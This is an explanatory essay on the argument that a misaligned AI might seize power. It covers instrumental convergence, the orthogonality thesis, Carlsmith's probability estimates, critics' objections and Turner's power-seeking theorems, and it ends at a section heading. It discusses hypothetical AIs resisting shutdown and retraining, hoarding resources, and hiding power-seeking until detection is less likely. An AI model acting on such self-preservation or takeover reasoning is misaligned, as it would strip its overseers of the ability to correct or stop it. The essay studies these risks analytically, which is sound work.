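# From misaligned goals to AI takeover: why an AI with strange values might seize power, and whether it could

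## The argument in six premises

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over what happens on Earth and humans can no longer reverse it. A number of AI researchers and philosophers think a takeover is likely if companies build systems that are far more capable than people and have goals people do not share. They reason that control over the world helps with almost any goal, so a capable enough system has a reason to seek control even if it hates no one. Philosophers call this the argument from power-seeking, and Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review it in *Artificial Intelligence* as one of two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

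### Goals, misalignment and control

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal, as a traveller wants a plane ticket in order to get to New York. "Wants" is shorthand here. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has worked on this problem for two decades, sets a modest standard, counting an AI as goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish meets this standard within a chess game. When an opponent blocks one of its plans, it finds another, and it needs no feelings about winning to do so.

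A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers or users want it to have. The difference can be trivial. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned by definition but hardly a danger to anyone.

The standard example from the other end of the scale is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing an AI's goals, leaving it with the sole final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI resists every attempt to change that goal and converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Paperclips stand in for any goal that is harmless in small amounts, has no natural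 stopping point and leaves out everything people care about.

Bostrom's AI is a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every task that matters, including science, strategy and persuasion. A champion chess computer does not qualify, because it is good at only one thing. Bostrom also excludes the scientific community as a whole, because although it can do things no single person can, it is not integrated enough to count as one intellect.

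Power, in this debate, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, weapons, computing hardware, political influence and other people's trust are all forms of it. A takeover is the extreme case of gaining power. Paul Christiano, who co-invented the technique of training chatbots on human ratings and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, defined a takeover in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026. He said one has happened when AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth the way humans do now, and when anyone who wanted to stop them, even a US president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A system that steals money or escapes from its servers has not taken over by this definition, because people could still stop it.

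### The premises

The argument needs six claims.

1. An AI agent pursues goals that humans do not share.
2. Power would help it achieve them.
3. By the AI's own standards, attempting a takeover beats its best peaceful option, that is, the best result it can expect without an attempt.
4. An attempt could succeed.
5. Once in control, the AI would optimise hard: it would push the world as far as possible towards its goal, whatever this did to everything else.
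6. The result would be a disaster for humans.

Suppose a company puts a very capable AI in charge of its paperclip business, and the AI's only final goal turns out to be making paperclips. More steel, electricity and computers mean more paperclips, so premise 2 holds easily. Premise 3 is harder to establish. The AI can keep working for the company and get a steady output of paperclips for as long as the company keeps it running. Or it can try to seize control, which might bring vastly more paperclips but might also end with engineers noticing and shutting it down. Premise 4 concerns whether the engineers would lose. Under premise 5, an AI that wins turns all the land and metal it can reach into factories, rather than stopping at a comfortable supply of paperclips. The people who were using that land and metal lose them, which gives premise 6.

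These premises are more independent than the story suggests. Premise 2 can be true of an agent while premise 3 is false. For example, almost any employee would benefit from more money, but very few embezzle it. Premises 3 and 4 are linked, because the AI's choice depends partly on how likely it thinks it is to succeed. But that estimate can be wrong, so an overconfident AI might try and fail, while one that could succeed might never try. Premise 5 could be false even if a takeover happens, because an AI might seize control only to stop people interfering with it and then leave most of the planet alone.

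People believe premise 1 for two reasons. First, intelligence does not seem to bring any particular final goal with it, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. Second, developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that only approximates what they want, so the systems may learn to pursue the approximation instead. We can grant premise 1 for the sake of argument. The other five premises concern what a misaligned AI would do and what it could do without being stopped.

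Premise 6 refers to disaster rather than extinction because a takeover could leave people alive, just as gorillas still exist even though humans control their fate. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he would regard a takeover as terrible even if nobody died, because it would end human self-determination. MIRI expects extinction. It argues that an AI in control would find other uses for the air, water and sunlight that people need, and would have reason to remove the only species able to build a rival AI. Its industry might also overheat the planet before it did either. A commenter under the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* replied that a very powerful AI would give up so little by sparing humanity that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh any gain in resources. This reply challenges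 premise 5 but does not affect the argument that an AI might take over.

### How the argument developed

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro first set out the argument systematically in *The basic AI drives* (2008), a paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence. He argues that even a machine with a harmless goal, such as winning at chess, will be dangerous unless its designers take special care. A chess-playing robot that plans ahead has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while it is off. Omohundro found similar reasons for acquiring resources and using them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

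Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into two theses. The instrumental convergence thesis generalises Omohundro's drives. It holds that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve a very wide range of final goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence, high or low, "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". A brilliant AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating the digits of pi.

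Bostrom answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would see that such goals are pointless, or would work out what is morally right and act on it, mainly by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on a Wednesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and planning is what matters for predicting what an AI would do. Bostrom adds that the thesis would still hold even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, because some other desire might override them, or because a mind might become very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

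He admits some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. A more serious limit is that the thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which are likely. It could be true even if the minds that people actually build tend towards certain goals. So the thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it doesn't show that anyone will build a misaligned AI. Premise 1 therefore needs the point about training as well.

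Bostrom's conclusion joins the two theses. An AI that cares only about the digits of pi has reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats, and humans are both a possible threat and a physical resource. It might cooperate as long as cooperation yields the most digits. If it expected more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour would change at once. That condition is premise 3, and the paper does not estimate how often it would hold. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both theses to many more readers.

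By 2025 the emphasis had moved to training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of MIRI, argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains, a training program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody writes a goal into it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness because that taste led them to energy-rich food. Their descendants then invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. An AI trained to earn human approval might likewise end up with a preference that tracked approval during training. Once the AI had more control, the best way to satisfy that preference might be something far removed from human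 flourishing.

In the paperclip story, the programmers installed the wrong goal and the machine pursued it. MIRI, by contrast, thinks developers are nowhere near being able to install any goal they choose, even a bad one, so a future superintelligence would have a goal that nobody chose. The paperclips now stand for whatever that goal turns out to be. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively.

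### Carlsmith's probabilities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the most careful attempt to put numbers on the argument. It came after Bostrom's book and before the one by Yudkowsky and Soares. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and has since announced a move to Anthropic, a leading AI company, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. And their models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Such a system need not be superintelligent, since it could still be worse than people at many other tasks. These systems are listed in the table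 as "capable planning systems".

| Carlsmith's step (all by 2070) | Probability, given the steps before | Chance that every step so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building capable planning systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
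| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction would be one, and he thinks an unintended and permanent loss of control very probably would be too.

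Each probability in the middle column is conditional on the steps above it. The 40 per cent at step 5 is the chance that AI disempowers humanity by 2070 if misaligned systems are already in use and have already done about six times as much damage as Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith's overall chance of disempowerment by 2070 is much lower, at 5.4 per cent, because those earlier steps may not happen. Multiplying the six numbers gives the right answer only if the person estimating each one really imagines that the earlier steps have come true, which Carlsmith warns people find hard to do.

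Someone who accepts the first three premises and keeps Carlsmith's numbers for the last three gets about a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.247). Carlsmith's own total is about a fifth of that because he thought it 79 per cent likely that at least one of the first three premises would fail.

That figure is a fair first guess at the risk if premise 1 holds. Step 3 compares how hard two kinds of system are to build, but people might still decline to deploy the dangerous kind. Much of Carlsmith's doubt about step 4 also concerns deployment, since he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings and companies to have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. The 25 per cent therefore reflects both what a misaligned AI would do and whether people would give it the chance. It could well be too low for a superintelligence, since the systems he describes could be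 far less capable.

Carlsmith also has no separate step for whether a takeover attempt is worth it to the AI. His step 4 covers both premises 2 and 3, and his step 5 covers part of premise 3 again. He notes that a misaligned system might behave well long after its deployment because open power-seeking is not yet worth the risk of detection, and might change course once other events have weakened human society enough. But he does not assign a separate probability to the AI judging an attempt worthwhile.

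He asks readers to treat all the numbers as rough. When he used low and high estimates for each step, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. Splitting an argument into many steps can lower the overall probability, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. To check for this, he redid the calculation with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. Catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps, which would make the true probability higher.

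In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the separate steps. Steps 1 and 2 can be checked most directly as time passes. If a reader in late 2026 regards both as settled and sets them to 100 per cent, Carlsmith's other four numbers from 2021 multiply to about 10 per cent, without any added pessimism about AI's goals or the human response.

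The gap between 10 per cent and MIRI's 90 is still very large, and much of it comes from premise 4. MIRI pictures an AI at least as capable as a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people. An attempt by such an AI to seize power would almost certainly succeed, which also makes premise 3 easy to accept, because the AI would risk almost nothing by trying. Carlsmith puts less weight on a sudden leap in ability and more on a period in which people catch and correct increasingly severe failures. A commenter on the forum copy of *The Problem* likewise objected that MIRI's conclusions rely on AI passing very quickly from near-human to far superhuman ability.

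### Which premise the critics reject

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, whom Thorstad cites, doubt the dangerous form of premise 1 because language models understand moral reasons well and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. Thorstad rejects the step from premise 2 to premise 3 because an agent can find power useful and still care too much about other things to disempower humanity for it. Some critics reject premise 3 by appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a party better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whom Thorstad also cites, challenge premise 4 by questioning whether anyone can build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity.

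Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. If intelligence meant the ability to get one's way, premise 4 would be true by definition. Carlsmith's version avoids this problem because he defines "more intelligent" as better at abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and explicitly excludes success at achieving objectives.

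Some philosophers reject Carlsmith's Premise 6. Thorstad lists Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, who hold that the world is no worse because possible people never come to exist. Others have suggested that humanity's successors might be wiser than humanity. These claims are about the value of the long-term future. Premise 6 concerns only how the people alive at the time would fare, so someone who welcomed the successors could still accept it.

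## Why different goals recommend the same means

Premise 2 holds that power would help a misaligned AI achieve its goals. The usual case for it starts from goals that sound harmless. Crawford (2023), an essayist who ends up sceptical of the wider argument, uses the examples of playing chess, fetching coffee and calculating the digits of pi. An AI with any of these goals will tend to do better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable and gets more resources. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow calls these means self-preservation, desire preservation, self-improvement and resource acquisition.

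None of the four serves every conceivable goal. Exceptions are easy to invent, and they help show which kinds of goal make power attractive.

### Staying switched on

Omohundro's point about the chess robot also applies to a robot that fetches coffee, which can't finish the job if someone switches it off. The robot doesn't have to care about its own body. If a second robot would fetch the coffee just as reliably, the first has no reason to avoid being scrapped. An AI has reason to protect the existence of something that will pursue its goal, whether or not that is the AI itself.

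An AI whose final goal was to be switched off would have a reason not to preserve itself. A less contrived exception is an AI that cares only about the near future, a possibility that AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out. A translation program that cared only about the sentence it was translating would gain nothing from existing tomorrow.

### Keeping the same goal

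Suppose the owners of the pi calculator want it to calculate a different number. By the AI's present standards, this change is about as bad as being destroyed, because either way it stops calculating pi. So it has a reason to prevent the change. This matters for safety because it would give a misaligned AI a reason to resist engineers who discovered the problem and tried to retrain it.

The exception is an AI whose final goal is to do whatever its users want. If they wanted it to have a different final goal, accepting the change would serve its current one.

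Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that the reasoning fails for ordinary goals too. Instrumental rationality asks an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Suppose a paperclip AI lets engineers turn it into a staple AI on Tuesday. It makes paperclips on Monday, when it wants them, and makes none on Wednesday, when it no longer does. It never neglects a goal it has at the time, so giving up the goal was not irrational.

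The natural reply is that the AI made its choice while it still wanted paperclips, and could foresee that there would be fewer of them. Whether the choice was a mistake depends on how the AI scores the future. Let V₀ be what the agent values today, Vₜ what it will value at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. One kind of agent maximises E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)], the expected total value of the future as judged by today's goals. Another maximises E[Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ)], the expected total when each moment is judged by the goals the agent will have then. Suppose the AI can make 1,000 paperclips a day or, after the change, 1,000 staples, and would then value each staple as much as it now values a paperclip. An agent that judges by today's goals expects its daily score to fall from 1,000 to zero, so it resists the change. An agent that judges each day by that day's goals is indifferent, and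 would even welcome a new goal that was easier to satisfy.

In a discussion of the paper, Southan accepted that developers may well build AIs with lasting preferences about the future, and that such AIs would protect those preferences. But that is a forecast about what people will build, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would apply to almost any superintelligence, including one unlike any mind we know. Southan and colleagues deny that rationality alone establishes that conclusion.

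Even if this objection is right, it applies to only one of the four means, preserving one's goals. A paperclip AI that didn't mind becoming a staple AI could still resist being switched off, and it would still want steel. Its indifference would help engineers who wanted to retrain it, provided it had no other reason to keep its goals. But most of the goals people worry about concern the long-term future, and an AI with such a goal looks much more like the agent that judges by its current goals.

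### Self-improvement and resources

More memory, a faster processor or a better algorithm helps an AI whether its goal is to win at chess or to calculate pi, and greater skill at science or planning would help with almost any ambitious project. An exception is a program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, since no improvement could help it find a better move. Self-improvement can also conflict with keeping one's goals. An AI that designs a smarter successor has to make sure the successor shares its goals, a problem its own makers failed to solve.

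Resources are most obviously useful when a goal has no upper limit. An AI that aims to calculate digits of pi can always calculate more of them with more computers. Resources don't help with a goal such as using as little electricity as possible, and they would seem to help little with a goal that an AI can finish. AI Impacts makes an exception for "easily satiable" goals, which an agent can almost fully meet with limited resources.

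Bostrom thought that some of these goals were less safe than they look. In an example that Crawford quotes, an AI wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the AI cares about nothing else, it would still prefer a tiny gain to none. Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, has a similar example of an AI that wants only to keep a button pressed. It builds a fortress round the button, and there is always a further plan that uses up another star to make it slightly more certain that the button stays pressed.

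Crawford objects that nobody has a reason to build such a machine. A paperclip company wants a profit, so it would not flood its own market, and an AI that understood return on investment would not use up a star to calculate an extra decimal place. He thinks a harmless goal becomes dangerous only under extreme pressure to optimise, and that designers should avoid applying it.

This is a good point about the goals developers intend, but under premise 1 the AI has ended up with a goal they didn't intend. The pressure could come from the AI itself, if it wanted those extra decimal places. The objection does show how much the examples depend on the AI having no competing concern, even a trivial one. If it disliked spending electricity even slightly, it would count its 32 paperclips once or twice and stop. Arbital's answer is that a restrained AI might hand the job to an unrestrained one, much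 as the sorcerer's apprentice delegated fetching water. Crawford calls this piling speculation on speculation. This argument is weaker than the one about pi, because it needs an AI that cares about its own effort but not its assistant's.

An experiment that OpenAI published in 2020 is a modest example of resource-seeking. Researchers trained pairs of agents on tens of millions of games of hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them, although the researchers rewarded them only for hiding successfully. Carlsmith took this as evidence that AI systems discover the usefulness of controlling resources. Crawford considers it weak evidence, because the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers had started using them. Both readings seem fair,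 since the hiders found an instrumental goal that nobody had given them, but they found it because they had an opponent. The resources were also close by, and the rules let the hiders take them with almost no effort.

### What counts as helping

The argument so far relies on the word "helps" without defining it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and considers two from the philosophical literature. On probabilistic views, roughly, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to come about. On fit-based views, whether an action promotes a goal depends on how well the action, or what it brings about, fits with the goal. Sharadin argues that neither account supports a dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

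On the simplest probabilistic view, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. If a robot already has a 99.99 per cent chance of fetching the coffee, taking over the city's power grid might raise that to 99.991, so the takeover would promote the goal. Checking the kettle twice would promote it too, and we can't yet tell which of these the robot will do, or whether it will do either.

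One way round this is to drop the word and treat the AI as an expected utility maximiser, an agent that scores outcomes by a utility function and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score. Such an agent compares seizing the grid with everything else it could do, instead of judging whether seizing it would promote its goal. This gives a definite prediction only if we know the AI's options and how much it values each outcome. The informal thesis was attractive because it seemed to make predictions without that knowledge.

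In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Arepo (2026) goes further and suspects that nobody can repair the definition. Arepo, who disclaims expertise in the field, thinks the concept may be too unclear to have predicted anything about real systems, and that on the most charitable reading it predicts badly. This seems too strong a verdict on the four means considered individually. For example, the statement "An AI that wants as many digits of pi as possible would get more of them with more computers" is clear and true. The problem arises when people treat such statements as forecasts of behaviour.

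### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad locates the gap by separating three claims that often travel under the same name. Applied to power, they are:

1. Power would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

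In his original definition, Bostrom describes claim 1 as "implying" claim 2, but Thorstad thinks this skips a difficult step. Claim 1 is about individual goals, while claim 2 is about agents, which usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one.

He uses himself as the example. Money would help with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might bend these scruples occasionally, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a very large gain. Assuming he could get away with it removes the fear of prison, so only his other values would hold him back.

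Claim 3 is stronger still. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, which is a mild form of seeking power. Far fewer people commit robbery, and hardly anyone tries to gain total control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because they would be unlikely to succeed, but also because most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing. An AI might likewise value some power and sometimes seek it, without wanting nearly enough power to disempower anyone. The difficulty is clear without mathematics, though Turner, Gallow, Tarsney and others have tried to settle formally how much follows from claims about goals in general.

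Carlsmith and others reply that people refrain from seizing power partly for ethical reasons and partly because they lack the opportunity. No one can take over the world alone, and anyone who tries needs thousands of helpers, who may refuse. Most people never face the choice, so we learn little from their restraint about what they would do if taking control were easy and certain to succeed. Most of us would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque, and we wouldn't have to be greedy to do so. On this view, an AI that could take control as easily as crossing the street wouldn't need an unusual appetite for power to do it.

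The two examples also differ in that robbing a bank hurts people, as taking over the world would, while crossing the street does not. The cheque example shows that an agent with ordinary desires will collect a huge benefit when nothing it cares about stands in the way. To apply this to a takeover, we have to add that the AI cares little about what happens to people. Carlsmith's side has an answer to that as well, which is that an AI with alien goals may lack the concern for welfare, fairness and law that stops Thorstad from robbing a bank. So the disagreement is about what else the AI values, which we can't infer from the fact that power is useful.

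### How strange the goal has to be

Misalignment alone doesn't supply the missing indifference to human disempowerment. Thorstad gives the example of an AI that slightly overvalues green tea. It is misaligned, yet it might be horrified by the thought of disempowering anyone. He suggests two stronger notions that could supply the indifference. "Catastrophic underweighting" means that the AI considers some kinds of human disempowerment much less bad than it should. "Rapid swamping" means that the AI values something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the disvalue of disempowerment.

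A made-up scoring rule shows the difference between giving human control little weight and giving it a large weight that is still outweighed. Suppose an AI gains one point for every tonne of paperclips and loses D points if humanity permanently loses control of its future. Leaving aside the risk of failure, the AI prefers a takeover whenever it would yield more than D extra tonnes. If D is 1,000, the output of one steelworks could be enough, and the AI has catastrophically underweighted human control. If D is a billion billion, the penalty seems enormous, but the paperclips could still outweigh it. The Earth contains roughly two billion trillion tonnes of iron, and if the AI could eventually use just 1 per cent of it, the gain would be about twenty times the loss.

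We could make the same AI safe in this respect by changing how it values paperclips. If their total value levelled off at a million points, any D above a million would be enough, however strange the AI's fondness for paperclips. The AI would also be safe in this respect if it ruled out disempowering humanity, no matter how many paperclips it could gain. Many people rule out bank robbery in this way, without considering how much money would make it worthwhile.

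A goal's strangeness is therefore a poor guide to its danger. An AI that wants only a single perfect stamp has a very strange goal but little use for vast resources. Conversely, the green tea example is harmless only if the extra value stays small in total. If every additional cup that a human drinks adds the same small amount, without limit, the AI might eventually prefer a world in which it keeps a vast human population alive, under its control, and drinking tea.

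The argument from power-seeking works best for an AI whose goal extends far into the future and keeps rewarding extra resources up to a very large scale, and which has no other value strong enough to rule out disempowering people. Many imaginable goals fit this description, but Thorstad objects that nobody has shown that training will produce them. The known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal are mostly small. For instance, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value the keys as well. Where there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer and narrower as developers train more capable systems on a wider range of situations.

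That is a reasonable expectation about errors that show up in training. It is less reassuring about how an AI weighs human control against some other goal, because training gives the AI few or no chances to take over the world, and so gives people few chances to correct what it would do. An error in that weighing could therefore go unnoticed, but it wouldn't necessarily be large enough to matter or in the dangerous direction.

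### Knowing what people value

Thorstad also takes up Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's point about the moral understanding of language models. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living human tumours to run medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with this sole aim. It proposed several sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone to speed up the research, it refused and explained that the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering.

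The standard reply is that an AI could know human values without acting on them. A fraudster may use a good understanding of the victim's hopes to commit the fraud. Bostrom's paperclip AI could pass any exam in moral philosophy and still not care about the answers. A conversation also reveals little about whether a system cares about human values, since a misaligned AI that understood what people wanted to hear would give the same replies. Thorstad himself grants that a system intent on disempowering humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

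Still, his point weakens the version of the story in which programmers write the wrong goal into a machine. A language model already understands much of what people mean by "cure cancer" before anyone sets it to work, so developers no longer have to spell out every exception in code. They can try to train the model to act on that understanding. The remaining risk is that training gives it a different goal, and its moral understanding does not by itself protect against that.

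The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a cruder version of the objection. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, stands by his view that most scenarios of AI doom are "preposterous", including the paperclip maximiser that uses our bodies as raw material. In an earlier passage, reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he argues that a system that pursued one goal while remaining oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and put it in charge. The AI that Bostrom had in mind isn't oblivious, since it knows that people don't want to be turned into paperclips. But if Pinker means that a useful AI would have to balance many considerations, and that developers would notice if it didn't, his objection is close to Thorstad's, and it raises the same question of whether the AI balances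 them because it cares about them or because people are watching.

Pinker also objects in his letter that the scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit, whereas any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger to whom Pinker addressed the letter, replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 in every way, and cites research in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. This dispute is relevant to whether a takeover could succeed, but not to whether control would be useful to an AI that could get it.

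Pinker's best-known objection concerns motives. In the ArtsJournal passage, he says that takeover scenarios assume that intelligence brings a will to power, when the two just happen to occur together in humans. He has also mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". As a reader pointed out under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, this misunderstands the other side. Instrumental convergence was meant to explain why an AI with no such lust might still seek control. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a passage that illustrates the point, taken from *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project. The AI in that story spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone because people have become "too much of an impediment".

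## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The examples so far each involve a single goal, such as making paperclips, computing digits of pi or fetching a cup of coffee. A theorem could also cover goals that nobody has thought of. In the best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in a certain kind of simplified world, most goals make it best to keep options open and avoid shutdown. They wanted to clarify a dispute between researchers who expected intelligent machines to seek power and those, like Pinker, who thought this fear came from projecting human instincts onto machines. The critics discussed here accept the proofs but disagree about what "most goals" means and how much of a takeover scenario the simplified world can represent.

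### A game for one player

The simplified world is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices. It resembles a one-player board game whose positions are called states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the rules give the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. Each state also has a reward, a number for how good it is to be in that state. The full list of rewards is the reward function, R, which represents the agent's final goal.

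A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare policies, we add up the rewards the agent collects over time, usually counting later rewards for less. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. An agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on scores

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 if γ is 0.9 and to 100 if γ is 0.99. An agent with γ near 0 gives little weight to rewards beyond its next move, while one with γ near 1 values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. The optimal policy has the highest expected score, and V(s, R) is that score when the agent starts from state s under reward function R.

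Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In the model, this becomes the agent's best score averaged over many reward functions. Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions, and let E be the average over D. Then

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, R) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over all future steps into an average per step. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the reward is 1 at every step, the discounted total is 10. Subtracting the present reward leaves 9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 1, the average reward per step.

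Suppose that every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can either stay in its current state forever or move to one other state and stay there, the current state's power is 2/3 at any γ above 0, because the larger of two random numbers is 2/3 on average. This state has more power than shutdown because having more options raises the chance that one of them is good.

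Power in this sense depends on which goals we average over. If D contains only the goal of being in the shutdown state, that state has as much power as any state can have. The definition also measures only what the agent can achieve, so an agent can gain power without anyone else losing it.

### Most reward functions

The two main results compare the options that different states and actions leave open. For each policy, we can record how much time, after discounting, the agent would spend in each state. The options at a state are all the records that some policy could produce from there. One set of options contains a copy of another if we can swap the labels on some states and then find everything in the smaller set inside the larger one. In slightly simplified form, the results are:

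1. If the options at state s contain a copy of the options at state t, then Power(s) ≥ₘₒₛₜ Power(t).
2. If the options after action a contain a copy of the options after action b, and the agent can reach the states involved only by choosing a or b now, then P(a is optimal) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(b is optimal).

An inequality written with ≥ₘₒₛₜ compares its two sides across every possible way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. It holds if, for every reward function, at least as many shuffles make the left side larger as make the right side larger. (The full definition shuffles probability distributions over reward functions in the same way.) Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the larger set of options can't lose, although it can tie.

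A small example shows where the majority comes from. An agent can either shut down or stay on, and if it stays on it can settle in any one of n final outcomes. It cares only about where it ends up, and we draw the rewards for shutdown and for each of the n outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. All n + 1 rewards are equally likely to be the highest, so shutting down is best with probability 1/(n + 1) and staying on is best with probability n/(n + 1). The probability that staying on is best is two-thirds when n is 2 and 99 per cent when n is 99.

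*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the same count with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these endings have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Dying has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the other four favour avoiding the ghost.

The small case assumes an agent that looks far enough ahead. Suppose that staying on leads first to an empty corridor and then to the n outcomes. An agent that looked only one step ahead would compare the corridor with shutdown, and random rewards would favour each half the time. Turner and colleagues prove a version that applies to many more environments for agents at the other extreme, which care only about their average reward over the very long run. These agents tend not to end up in any one particular state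 for ever, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which is a state with no way out. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

Even in the model, the action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. In one example, an action leads to a position with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can reach any of three final outcomes. Another action leads to a position with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of them. The first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. For the rest it is a detour, because the best outcome is one of the two that the agent could reach more directly through the second action. So the claim that optimal agents seek power is not true by definition, and it can fail when gaining power takes time.

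### Agents that are not optimal

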